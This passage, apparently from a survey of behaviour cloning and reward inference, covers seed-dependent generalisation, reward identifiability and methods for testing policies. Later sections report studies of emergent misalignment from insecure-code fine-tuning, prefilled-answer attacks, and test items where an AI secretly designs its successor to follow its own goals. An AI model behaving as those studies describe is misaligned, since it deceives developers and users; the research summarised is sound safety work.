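Copying the predictions is a form of behaviour cloning with another model as the expert. The weak models learned to match the strong model's next-token probabilities on ordinary statements about cities, but they got no better at the mixed questions after fine-tuning. Copying the internal states helped, although most of the gain disappeared if the copying stopped before fine-tuning. This is direct evidence that models that behave similarly on one set of inputs can still differ in ways that matter on another.

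However, the imitation was incomplete. After copying the strong model's predictions, each weak model agreed with it on the most probable next token in 83% or 84% of cases, up from 81%. A closer copy might have transferred more, but a similar test on language models makes this less likely.

That test used Pythia, a family of open language models with ten versions at each size that differ only in their seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned them on which city each of 400 invented people lived in and which country each city was in. They then tested whether the models could name the country for people whose country had never appeared as an answer in training. Depending on the seed, accuracy was 21% to 32% for models with 160 million parameters and 30% to 54% for models with 410 million. Copying a strong model's predictions raised agreement to between 92% and 96%, but accuracy stayed close to that of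 ordinary fine-tuning. Copying its internal states raised one weak model's accuracy from 22% to 40%.

All of these models are small, and the facts are artificial. Yang and Park say they don't know whether the same happens in larger models, and they found no measurement that reliably identifies a good model before fine-tuning.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from larger models. The researchers fine-tuned language models with up to 32 billion parameters on 128 examples of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, training each model three times. One model with 6.7 billion parameters scored 94.3% on new questions from the same collection, with a spread of 1.3 points between runs. On a set of science questions it scored 68.8%, with a spread of 13.3 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and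 the difference in spread varied between models and test sets.

Success on one unfamiliar test set was also a poor predictor of success on others. The largest model in one family scored 86.0% on one such set but 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. Boglioni and colleagues compared scores at different points within each training run, after removing the effect of overall progress on the original task. Scores on the same two test sets were positively correlated for some models and negatively correlated for others.

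Earlier work had already found that models trained from different seeds can diverge. Yang and Park credit McCoy and colleagues and D'Amour and colleagues, who both reported in 2020 that models with matching benchmark results can generalise differently. The newer experiment adds many more runs and interventions that help to explain the difference.

### What fixes a network's policy

A trained network, unlike a version space, can depend on the order of the demonstrations. Yang and Park took ten of their models and combined each one's initial weights with the data orders of the other nine. The best of the ten scored 41% on mixed questions, but its initial weights averaged 15% with the other data orders, and its data order averaged 18% with the other initial weights. They trained each combination only once, but across all 90, a model's original score did not predict how well its initial weights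 or its data order would do in other combinations.

Demonstrations alone do not fix the policy a neural network learns. If the network is flexible enough to allow different actions in a state the demonstrations don't show, then the architecture, the initial weights, the data order and the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) determine what it does there. If engineers fix all of these along with the demonstrations, and leave no other source of randomness, training always produces the same policy. Even then, they have no formula for predicting that policy and have to train the network to find out what it is.

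The theory's negative results still hold for neural networks. If nothing in the data bears on the locked door, a network's action there is also a guess. The positive results based on counting policies hold too, but for large networks their bounds are vacuous at any realistic amount of data. The bound based on prior mass could replace them only if someone could estimate p and show that training selects policies much as random drawing does.

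Information may also have to appear early enough in training to be useful. Yang and Park first trained some models on data that never related the Americas to the rest of the world, then added the missing relations in a second stage. After fine-tuning on the angle questions, none of 25 runs scored above 20.5% on the mixed ones. The evidence is limited, however, because the 25 runs came from only five original models. Since 78% of the ordinary models failed the same test, five ordinary models would all fail about 28% of the time.

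## Whether demonstrations identify what the demonstrator intended

Suppose the operator has demonstrated a speed in all 40 states of the corridor and the robot copies each speed. Only one policy fits the recordings, so the result doesn't depend on how the training procedure chooses among policies that fit. The engineers know what the operator does in every state but may still not know what the operator is trying to achieve.

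This matters when the environment changes. If the company fits the robot with tyres that grip wet floors, the policy still makes it go slow there. An operator who slowed down to avoid skids would now want it to go fast, while one who slowed down to avoid splashing the walls would not. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a similar problem in finance. Trading records show what investors do when transactions aren't taxed, but economists can't predict the effect of a tax without knowing what the investors want.

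Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover an expert's reward function from the expert's behaviour. The main difficulty, which Ng and Russell (2000) described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is that many reward functions make the same policy optimal.

### One policy, many reward functions

A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every action is then as good as every other. Ng and Russell suggested excluding such answers by looking for a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Their method also penalises reward functions that are non-zero in many states, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. These rules pick out one reward function, but they reflect the learner's inductive bias and add no evidence about the demonstrator.

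Reward functions can also be equivalent in less obvious ways. Theorists often discount later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose an operator gets a bonus of 9 points when the robot enters the canteen and a penalty of 10 when it leaves. If the robot leaves one step later, the penalty is discounted to 9 points and cancels the bonus. If the operator also gets a penalty of 1 for each further step the robot stays, the total is zero however long it stays. Nobody could tell this operator from one who is indifferent to the canteen. Theorists call this kind of change to the reward function potential shaping, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment.

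*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to the reward function can't be detected even with unlimited data. These depend on how the demonstrator chooses actions. If the demonstrator always takes the best action, the learner can tell which action is best but not by how much. A demonstrator who sometimes errs can reveal more, if the learner knows how the chance of an error depends on how much reward it loses.

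The usual model of such an expert is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. In one version, the expert picks the better of two actions 73% of the time if it is worth one point more and 88% of the time if it is worth two points more, so an observer can infer the size of the difference from the frequencies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for this kind of expert, only potential shaping and one other kind of change are undetectable.

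The other change moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Suppose going slow on a wet floor gives zero reward, and going fast there leads to a skid 10% of the time. The table compares two operators, ignoring anything that happens later in the delivery.

| Operator | Reward for going fast without a skid | Reward for a skid | Average if 10% of fast runs skid | Average if 50% of fast runs skid |
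|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes skids | +1 | −10 | −0.1 | −4.5 |
| Likes skids | −1 | +8 | −0.1 | +3.5 |

In the original building, going fast is worth −0.1 to both operators, so both prefer to go slow by the same margin. Even unlimited recordings from that building would not tell them apart. In a building with slipperier floors, the first would still go slow and the second would go fast. A robot that learned from the first operator but inferred the second's reward function would skid on purpose there.

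Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever an action's outcomes have different probabilities in a new environment, a reward function that fits the old data can give that action any average reward there. The proof requires rewards that may depend on an action's outcome. If the reward can depend only on the current state and the action, this ambiguity disappears, but the reward function can then penalise a skid only if skidding is itself a state.

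If the robot stays in the same building and only has to act optimally there, the ambiguity does no harm, because every reward function that fits a fully known optimal policy leads to the same optimal actions. But trajectories provide less information than the full policy. If the operator never visits the basement, the rewards there could be almost anything, as long as they don't make a trip there worthwhile. A robot that starts in the basement can't tell from the recordings what the operator would want it to do.

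### What a second environment adds

Data from a second expert with the same aims can narrow the possibilities if that expert faces different conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an expert who values reward but also some randomness in their own actions, with a weight of λ on the randomness. They prove that every reward function compatible with such an expert's policy π has the form

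r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states).

Here v(s) is the value of state s to the expert. The policy does not constrain v, so any choice of v gives a reward function that fits. The robot with 40 states and two speeds has 80 unknown rewards. The policy provides only 40 independent probabilities, one per state, so 40 numbers remain free.

A second expert with a different discount factor can help identify the rewards. For example, an operator can hand over a parcel at the front desk for a reward of x, or carry it further and earn y one step later. Nothing else earns a reward. With λ = 1, the log odds of stopping at the desk are x − γy. If an operator with γ = 0.5 stops half the time, x must be half of y, but the rewards could be 1 and 2 or 10 and 20. If a more patient operator with γ = 0.9 and the same rewards stops 31% of the time, x − 0.9y is −0.8. Only x =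 1 and y = 2 fit both operators.

Cao and colleagues prove that two such experts identify the reward function up to a constant if their environments or discount factors differ in a suitable way. Behaviour alone cannot determine the constant, because adding it to every reward changes neither policy. Rolland and colleagues show how to check the condition by combining the two environments' transition probabilities in one matrix and counting its linearly independent columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this count is one less than twice the number of states.

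The corridor fails this test if the two operators differ only in patience. The robot reaches the next section at either speed, so the choice of speed doesn't affect which states follow. A patient operator and an impatient one would therefore act identically, and the second operator's demonstrations would add no information.

Some aims cannot be inferred from demonstrations, however many experts the engineers observe. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward function is never identifiable, even up to a constant, if part of the state, such as stock prices or the weather, changes regardless of what the expert does. If rain determines whether the floor is wet, an operator who dislikes every wet section would steer a robot the same way as one who doesn't mind them. The difference would matter only if the robot could dry the floor. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which data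 from several experts are enough for optimal behaviour in a new environment, even though the reward function remains uncertain.

These results assume that the engineers know each policy exactly, but they have to estimate it from recordings. Cao and colleagues point out that small errors can matter a lot if the two experts' conditions are similar. In the parcel example, if the second operator had γ = 0.55 and the same rewards, they would stop 47.5% of the time. Engineers who measured 45.5% would estimate y at 3.6 instead of 2.

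### Choosing demonstrations to teach a reward

A teacher who knows the reward function can choose which demonstrations to give the learner. According to *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019), Cakmak and Lopes (2012) proposed the first algorithm for teaching inverse reinforcement learners in this way. Brown and Niekum (2019) improved on it by allowing for equivalent reward functions. Both methods assume that the learner has access to the teacher's policy. Lopes and Melo consider this unrealistic, and their own learner needs only the demonstrations.

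In one five-state example, the learner starts in a state where one action leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the other leads to a junction. From the junction, one action leads to a room that gives a reward of 2 per step, and the other to a room that gives none. With a discount factor above 0.5, the best plan is to go to the junction and then to the room with a reward of 2. Two demonstrations, one in the starting state and one at the junction, are enough to teach this plan.

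The learner assigns each state the highest value it can, while making every demonstrated action better than the alternatives by a small margin. If the only demonstration were at the junction, it would learn only that one of the two rooms there is worse than the other. It would give everything else the same value and have no preference among actions in the starting state.

Even with both demonstrations, the learner doesn't recover the true reward function. Its rule assigns the same reward to the room whose true reward is 1 and the room whose true reward is 0, because the teacher avoided both. This doesn't matter as long as the room with a reward of 2 is available. If somebody locked that room, the learner's rule would give it no reason to prefer either of the other two. The teacher has taught a reward function that gives the right policy in this environment, which is all that Lopes and Melo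 require.

Teaching several learners with the same demonstrations can be impossible. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a second learner's attempts to reach the junction succeed only 5% of the time. This learner does best by settling for the room with a reward of 1. The two learners share a reward function but need different actions in the starting state, so no demonstration there suits both. Lopes and Melo also prove that whenever the demonstrations omit a state, two learners in different environments can derive different policies from them.

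### Experts who may not be rational

All these methods require a model of how the expert's aims lead to actions. Most algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning use one of three standard models, which amount to assuming that the expert is optimal apart from random errors. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that these models are too simple for most real situations.

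The operator brakes late in every delivery and sometimes scrapes a door frame. A learner that assumes errors are random will treat the late braking as a good action because it happens every time. It may then infer that the operator minds a scraped door frame less than a slight delay, when the operator is misjudging the distance.

A learner could try to infer the expert's failings along with the expert's aim. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show why this is difficult in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the person's aims into actions. The learner observes the policy p(R) and must infer both p and R from it.

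Without assumptions about how an operator's goals lead to actions, any reward function fits any policy. An operator who sometimes steers into a door frame may want to avoid it but brake too late, want to hit it every time but usually miss, or want nothing and steer from habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general claim by showing that, for any reward function, there is a planner (a rule that turns reward functions into policies) that ignores it and always produces the observed policy. Watching the operator in more environments need not help, because a planner can also be chosen to produce the new behaviour.

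A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. They then identify three absurd explanations that are among the simplest:

- The operator has no aims, and the planner outputs the operator's policy regardless.
- The operator gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
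- The operator loses 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The three explanations are simple because each can be built from the shortest program that describes a planner and reward function compatible with the operator. Applying that planner to its reward function gives the operator's policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the three. Each is therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. A robot that adopted the second explanation would copy the operator, including the late braking at the door frame.

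The same reasoning shows that simplicity can't distinguish an aim from its opposite. One plausible explanation is that the operator wants parcels to arrive intact and mostly steers well. Negating both the reward function and the planner gives another, in which the operator wants to smash parcels and consistently chooses actions that are bad for that purpose. The policy is the same and the program is hardly any longer.

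Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the plausible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because a realistic account of human failings contains many details. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect appeared to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. But the problem of opposite aims doesn't depend on the conjecture, and is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify what someone wants.

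People still manage to judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that a learner needs some of these assumptions too. The engineers could tell the robot that nobody wants smashed parcels. They could also ask the operator, but the answer is more behaviour, and the robot can use it only if it assumes that the operator tells the truth and knows what they want.

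### An argument against identification, premise by premise

Most engineers who clone behaviour never infer a reward function. They hope that a policy trained on good demonstrations will do what the demonstrator intended in new situations as well. A common argument against relying on this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The dataset is finite.
2. The policy class contains policies that agree on the dataset and differ elsewhere.
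3. Nothing in the data ranks these policies.
4. Therefore the data do not identify the intended policy.

It is true that the dataset is finite, but its size matters less than which states it covers and which policies the class contains.

Whether several policies fit the demonstrations depends on the learner's policy class. In the diamond game, two boards left the linear learner with only one policy, but a lookup table or a large neural network normally has many left.

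The data don't rank the remaining policies if they are deterministic, because they all have the same likelihood. But the training procedure favours some of them over others.

The conclusion therefore holds for the data on their own, but it doesn't show that training will produce an unintended policy. People who draw that further conclusion often rely on a counting argument: far more of the remaining policies are unintended than intended, so training will probably produce an unintended one. This argument works only if training is roughly equally likely to produce each of the remaining policies.

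Belrose and Pope objected in 2024 that such counting arguments also imply that neural networks should do badly on new examples of the same kind as their training examples, since most policies that fit the training examples do. In practice, networks usually do well on new examples, as in Mingard and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, so training is clearly not equally likely to produce every policy that fits.

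This objection defeats the counting argument but doesn't show that training favours the intended policy. After the dry week, for example, a preference for simplicity favours "always fast". The successes that Belrose and Pope cite are mostly on new examples from the same source as the training data, where the intended policy and many unintended ones give the same answers.

The two sides therefore disagree less about how many policies fit the demonstrations than about whether engineers can predict which one training will produce. If a network's inductive biases were as regular as those of a support vector machine, engineers could learn them by experiment and choose demonstrations accordingly. If the biases varied between training runs, as they did for the 278 models that differed only in their seeds, the same demonstrations might be enough to produce the intended policy in one run but not in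 another.

The opinion post *Training on aligned data mostly solves alignment* argues that a network trained on varied enough data learns a rule close to the ideal one. It adds that developers can turn any failures after deployment into new training data, and can pause the model on inputs unlike those it trained on. It also conjectures that a network's behaviour is essentially random in situations very different from its training data, so it would be unlikely to pursue a harmful goal there.

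The post contains no experiments of its own, but other work supports some of its claims. Varied training environments helped Lin and colleagues' robots in new rooms. Correcting failures after deployment works if the failures are visible and do little harm, but a collision with a person can do serious harm. The post also describes extremely capable systems as an unsolved challenge. Its claim that training a model on one thing does not cause it to do something else is easier to test, and experiments with language models contradict it.

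### Insecure code and broader misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a narrow set of bad demonstrations can change a language model's behaviour in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned models on conversations in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The models then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when it acts against what its developers or users want.

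In a control experiment, the user instead asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the assistant was being helpful by writing it. Models fine-tuned on these conversations did not become broadly misaligned, although the code was insecure in both datasets.

In behaviour cloning, the user's request is part of the state, so the two datasets paired similar actions with different states. The context of a demonstration can therefore affect how a learner generalises from it. But context doesn't logically determine the generalisation, because a policy that writes insecure code when asked for code, and otherwise behaves as before, would fit both datasets. The models fine-tuned on the first dataset learned something broader than that.

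Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked into why and found that the broad solution achieves a low loss with smaller changes to the model and is less sensitive to disturbances than the narrow one. To get a model that misbehaved only on the training topic, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other topics. This is evidence that when several policies fit the data, training favours one for measurable reasons, and that the favoured policy isn't always the narrow one.

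The preference may not be stable. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on checkpoints of OLMo3, an open family of language models. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different points in its initial training. In one training example, the code copied a file and then gave every user of the computer permission to change it. In one test question, a user said they had had enough of their husband and asked for advice. The same fine-tuning made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly over the course of initial training.

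Wen and colleagues averaged their results over four random seeds, so a single unlucky run is a poor explanation. The checkpoints came from a stage of training that used randomly shuffled data, so the kind of data didn't change between them either. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the internal representations linking insecure code to broader misbehaviour break down and recover during training, but they haven't shown this.

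Another of their tests needs no fine-tuning. The model is given three solved sums, with answers 1, 2 and 3, and then has to work out 68 − 60. Doing the sum gives 8, while adding one to the last answer gives 4, and both rules fit the demonstrations. The OLMo3 model with 32 billion parameters scored 81% on this kind of question after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable during training.

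Similar swings appeared when the model had to infer who it was supposed to be. It received about a hundred questions and answers containing harmless facts about a historical figure, such as the name of his dog. To answer the questions that followed, it had to work out who he was and recall something else about him. For one figure, accuracy varied between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints, although the model could name him about 90% of the time.

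The checkpoint can also affect how well safety training works. Wen and colleagues chose one checkpoint that did well on their tests and one that did badly, and fine-tuned both on the same 49,000 general examples and 1,000 safety examples. They then attacked each model by writing the first words of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. The first model scored 53% for robustness and the second 21%. Because they picked these two checkpoints for their very different scores, the gap is probably larger than it would be between two typical ones. A checkpoint that did well on one dataset often did badly on another, so developers can't choose a good checkpoint from a single test. Results were more consistent in larger models.

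### Changing what a model learns before fine-tuning

If a model's earlier training affects how it extends demonstrations, developers can try to change that training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text, and another the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. Two others got ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles, stories and research papers, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

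The test consisted of 4,174 questions that put an AI assistant in a difficult situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. For example, the assistant could design its successor to follow the developers' goals or, secretly, the assistant's own. Tice and colleagues had based the artificial documents on 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

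| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI systems choosing badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI systems choosing well | 9% | 6% |

Taken alone, the fall from 45% to 9% could mean the model had learned the answers to the test, since each of those questions had about 2,800 matching documents. The fall from 40% to 6% on the other questions is better evidence that it had learned something more general. However, the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format. Choosing between two written options also shows what the model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what it would do when it has to plan and act. The published error bars cover eight versions of the prompt but not separate training runs,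 whose results could also differ.

Besides demonstrating good choices, the documents explained why the AI system had rejected the alternative, which a recording of states and actions does not include. The reported comparison doesn't separate the effect of these explanations from the effect of the choices.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, including 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The same demonstrations thus produced policies whose rates of misaligned choices differed by 25 percentage points, because the models' earlier training text was different.

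Surprisingly, after this further training, the model trained earlier on text about AI systems making bad choices was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, though still more misaligned than the one trained on good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. If so, developers can't predict how a finished model will behave just by checking whether its training documents describe good or bad conduct.

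## Testing a cloned policy and asking the expert when candidates disagree

Tice and colleagues learned how their four models behaved only by questioning them after training. Engineers must similarly test a cloned policy to learn how it behaves, and what they can conclude from the results depends on what else they know about the policy.

### A teaching set as an exam

Because a teaching set leaves a learner with only one possible policy, it can also test an existing policy. Suppose engineers receive a policy for the diamond game and know only that it scores each slot by a weighted sum of slot number and edges. If it takes slot 6 on the first board of the teaching set and slot 1 on the second, it must play correctly on all 15,624 boards. The engineers don't need to know which data produced the policy or how training chose it.

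A test that confirms one exact policy can't be shorter than the smallest teaching set for it. In the class of policies with at most one slow section, for example, confirming "always fast" means checking all 20 sections.

The engineers can prove very little from the two boards about a policy from an unrestricted class. If the policy could be any lookup table, they would have to check every board. A language model or a robot with a camera has far too many states to check.

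Even checking every state isn't conclusive if the policy may choose actions at random. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish that such a policy always acts well. For example, a robot that slows down on wet floors 99% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing 100 checks. If the engineers can see the probability of each action, they only need to check each state once.

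### Testing aims instead of actions

Brown and colleagues wanted a kind of driving test for robots, one that accepts any policy that serves a person's aims well. They call a policy ε-value aligned with the person's reward function if

V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

Here V\*(s) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can earn from state s, and V(s) is the expected total reward the tested policy earns from there. Unlike regret, this standard compares the tested policy with the best possible policy, starting from every state. The always-fast robot therefore isn't aligned for small ε even in a corridor that is never wet, because wet sections still count as states.

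A short test exists if the robot chooses actions that maximise some reward function, and if that function and the person's are both weighted sums of the same known features. For each state, the tester works out the features the robot can expect to encounter after the best action and after a worse one. The robot's weights must score the first set higher. This gives a system of inequalities like the one in the diamond game, and the tester can again delete the redundant ones.

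If the robot can report its weights, the tester can verify it with one question. Otherwise the tester can ask it to compare pairs of trajectories. In one of the paper's examples, a robot on an island earns 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 for each step on land and loses 50 for each step in water. Two comparisons are enough to verify any robot that meets the conditions. The robot must prefer going to the goal over wandering on land, and land over water.

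A tester who can build environments needs only two to test a robot for every environment with the same states and reward function. In each state, the robot either stays there forever or takes a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst. Suppose the best state is worth 1 per step and the worst 0. In a state worth 0.6, an aligned robot should refuse a gamble with a 55% chance of the best state and accept one with a 65% chance. The first environment offers a slightly unfavourable gamble in every state, and the second a slightly favourable one. A robot that chooses correctly every time values each state within 0.05 of the person's value. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses at most 1 point out of 10 in any environment with these states and rewards. But the tester needs an answer in both environments for every state except the best and the worst, so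 a corridor with 40 states requires 76 answers.

Most clones do not meet the condition that the robot maximises a reward function. If a robot plans its actions from its aims, the tester can also use evidence about those aims to predict what it will do in other buildings. When a clone passes in both test environments, the tester learns only how it acts in those two.

The experiments don't settle how much this matters, because every robot tested met the conditions. Brown and colleagues generated misaligned robots in small grid worlds by giving each one random reward weights and computing its best policy, which guaranteed that the conditions held. Asking the robots for their weights or for trajectory comparisons identified all the misaligned ones. When the tester could only observe actions, the most accurate method was to check the robot along trajectories chosen to teach the reward function,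 and it identified nearly all of them.

In a driving simulator, where the tester had to infer the person's reward function from preferences, the best tests classified every case correctly when the person was simulated. One of them needed only six questions, selected from 100. In a pilot study using the researchers' own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72% on a set meant to contain roughly equal numbers of aligned and misaligned cases. The researchers decided which cases were truly aligned by looking at one trajectory per case, a procedure they describe as unjustified.

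### Counting failures in trial runs

Engineers who know nothing about the policy class can still run the policy and count its failures. If it fails in a fraction p of deliveries, the probability that n independent deliveries are all clean, meaning free of failures, is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After 300 clean deliveries, the engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. If one delivery fails, they need 473 in total to reach the same conclusion. To show with the same confidence that the robot fails less than once in a million deliveries, they need about three million clean ones.

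The size of the policy class doesn't affect this calculation, because the engineers fixed the policy before the trials began. If they tested 100 policies that each fail 1% of the time, about five would pass all 300 trials by luck.

Trial runs also reveal errors that don't show up in recorded demonstrations. For example, the robot that only repeats its previous speed would make a mistake on its first delivery.

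The result holds only for the conditions of the trials. If one delivery in a thousand crosses a wet floor, the always-fast robot has a 74% chance of meeting none in 300 deliveries. If it meets none, the engineers would conclude that it fails less than 1% of the time. They would be right about that building, but the robot might fail every day in one with a leaking roof.

The trials must also be independent, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that shared equipment, operators or continuous operation can make them correlated. If the floor stays wet or dry all day, engineers who run 300 deliveries over ten days have sampled only ten days' floors. Ten days without a failure show only that fewer than 26% of days cause failures.

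Real robots are slow to test. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, note that users can run a policy only a small number of times, and present a method for getting the tightest possible lower bound on performance from those runs. Small samples leave wide margins of error. If a robot succeeds in all of 20 trials, *Physical AI* puts the lower limit of the 95% interval for its success rate at 83.2%. For a policy that succeeds about half the time, *RoboLab* (2026) gives a margin of roughly 30 percentage points either way after 10 trials and 10 points after 100.

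Comparing two policies takes even more work. According to *Physical AI*, engineers need about 356 trials of each policy to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one, if they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the difference. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) found that a trustworthy comparison can take about ten times as many trials as researchers usually run, so some published differences may be noise.

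Researchers have found several ways to reduce the number:

- Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough saves up to 32% of trials, according to *Physical AI*.
- Scoring partial progress instead of only success or failure can save more, as *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also reports. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, cites a difference that took 80 trials to establish with pass-or-fail scores and 18 with graded ones.
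- Pairing real trials with simulated ones saves up to a quarter of the real trials if the two agree closely, and nothing if they don't, according to the same review.
- *AnyRank* (2026) ranks several policies at once with less waste than a separate correction for every pair.

Graded scores help engineers choose the better of two policies. They are less useful for detecting rare failures, because a robot can make excellent progress on average and still hit someone once in a thousand deliveries.

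### Guarantees from the training environments

A PAC-Bayes bound gives a guarantee without a separate set of test trials. It applies to a robot that draws its policy at random. Before seeing the training environments, engineers choose a probability distribution over policies, P₀. Training then changes it to a new distribution, P. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, used such a bound for neural policies that had learned from demonstrations. If the N environments are independent draws and costs lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

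expected cost in new environments ≤ average cost in the N environments + √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖P₀), measures how far training moved the distribution. If P always picks one policy, and P₀ gave that policy probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p), which also appears in the bound for guess and check.

Ren and colleagues kept the divergence small by training in two stages. They first trained a network on demonstrations and froze its weights, so that only a list of five or ten input numbers could vary. Different values made the robot act differently, such as by grasping a mug at different points on its rim. P₀ was a bell curve over these numbers. They then adjusted the curve by trial and error in new simulated environments. This stage needs a score for each attempt, which demonstrations alone don't supply.

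The table gives their guarantees, at 99% confidence, and the success rates they observed. The real-robot column has one figure for each of three sets of trials.

| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed | After cloning only | After adjustment | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 93.0% | 83.3% | 98.4% | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 1,000 | 88.8% | 84.2% | 93.7% | 80.0%, 86.7%, 93.3% |
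| Pushing boxes, hard | 1,000 | 79.1% | 74.9% | 86.4% | 80.0%, 80.0%, 80.0% |
| Indoor navigation | 1,000 | 74.1% | 65.4% | 79.9% | – |

For the mugs, the formula above could guarantee at most 90.8% success, even if training had left P₀ unchanged and the robot had never failed. Ren and colleagues obtained a guarantee of 93.0% with a tighter version.

In the easy pushing task, two of the three real-robot results fell below the guarantee. The theorem covers only the simulated distribution, so these results don't contradict it. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect camera images and small differences in physics caused the lower rates. But they aren't strong evidence of a shortfall, because each set used 15 boxes and one more success among the 45 attempts would have brought the overall rate up to the guaranteed level.

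Ordinary testing would have given a stronger guarantee for the mugs. The 98.4% came from 500 further simulated environments, and those results directly support a guarantee of about 96.5% success at the same confidence. PAC-Bayes has the advantage of not needing the extra 500. Both calculations treat the environments as more independent than they were, since all the simulated mugs were scaled copies of 50 originals.

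*PAC-DP* (2026) uses a PAC-Bayes bound to train diffusion policies and reports higher success rates than standard training, particularly with few demonstrations. But the bound limits the policy's training loss when measured on new data, and a low loss doesn't ensure that the robot rarely fails.

### Acting only where the candidates agree

Engineers can keep every plausible policy, instead of choosing one to test, and have the robot ask the expert when these candidates disagree. For deterministic policies, the version space can serve as the set of candidates. The two policies that remain after the dry week both go fast on dry floors, so the robot does the same without asking. On the first wet floor they disagree, so the robot asks, and the operator's answer removes "always fast". Each question removes at least one policy, so with a class of |Π| policies the robot asks at most |Π| − 1 questions.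 If the operator's policy is in the class, the robot never acts differently from the operator.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, extend this idea to experts whose actions vary and to environments that never restart. Earlier guarantees assume repeated episodes, but a sales representative who offends a client can't begin the relationship again. At each step, their imitator does the following:

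1. Weight each candidate policy by its prior probability times the probability it gave to all the actions the expert has chosen so far.
2. Rank the candidates by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any kept candidate gives it, and take the action with that probability.
4. With whatever probability is left over, let the expert choose.

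Suppose two candidates remain at the canteen door, one that slows down 30% of the time and one that slows down 50% of the time. The robot takes each action with the lowest probability that either candidate gives it, so it goes slow 30% of the time, goes fast 50% of the time, and asks the operator the remaining 20% of the time. As long as the expert's true policy is among those kept, the robot never takes an action on its own more often than the expert would, and so never takes one that the expert would never take.

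Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy stays among those kept forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior probability. Setting α to a hundredth of w makes this 99%. A smaller α is safer but keeps more candidates, which leads to more questions. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of actions, then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

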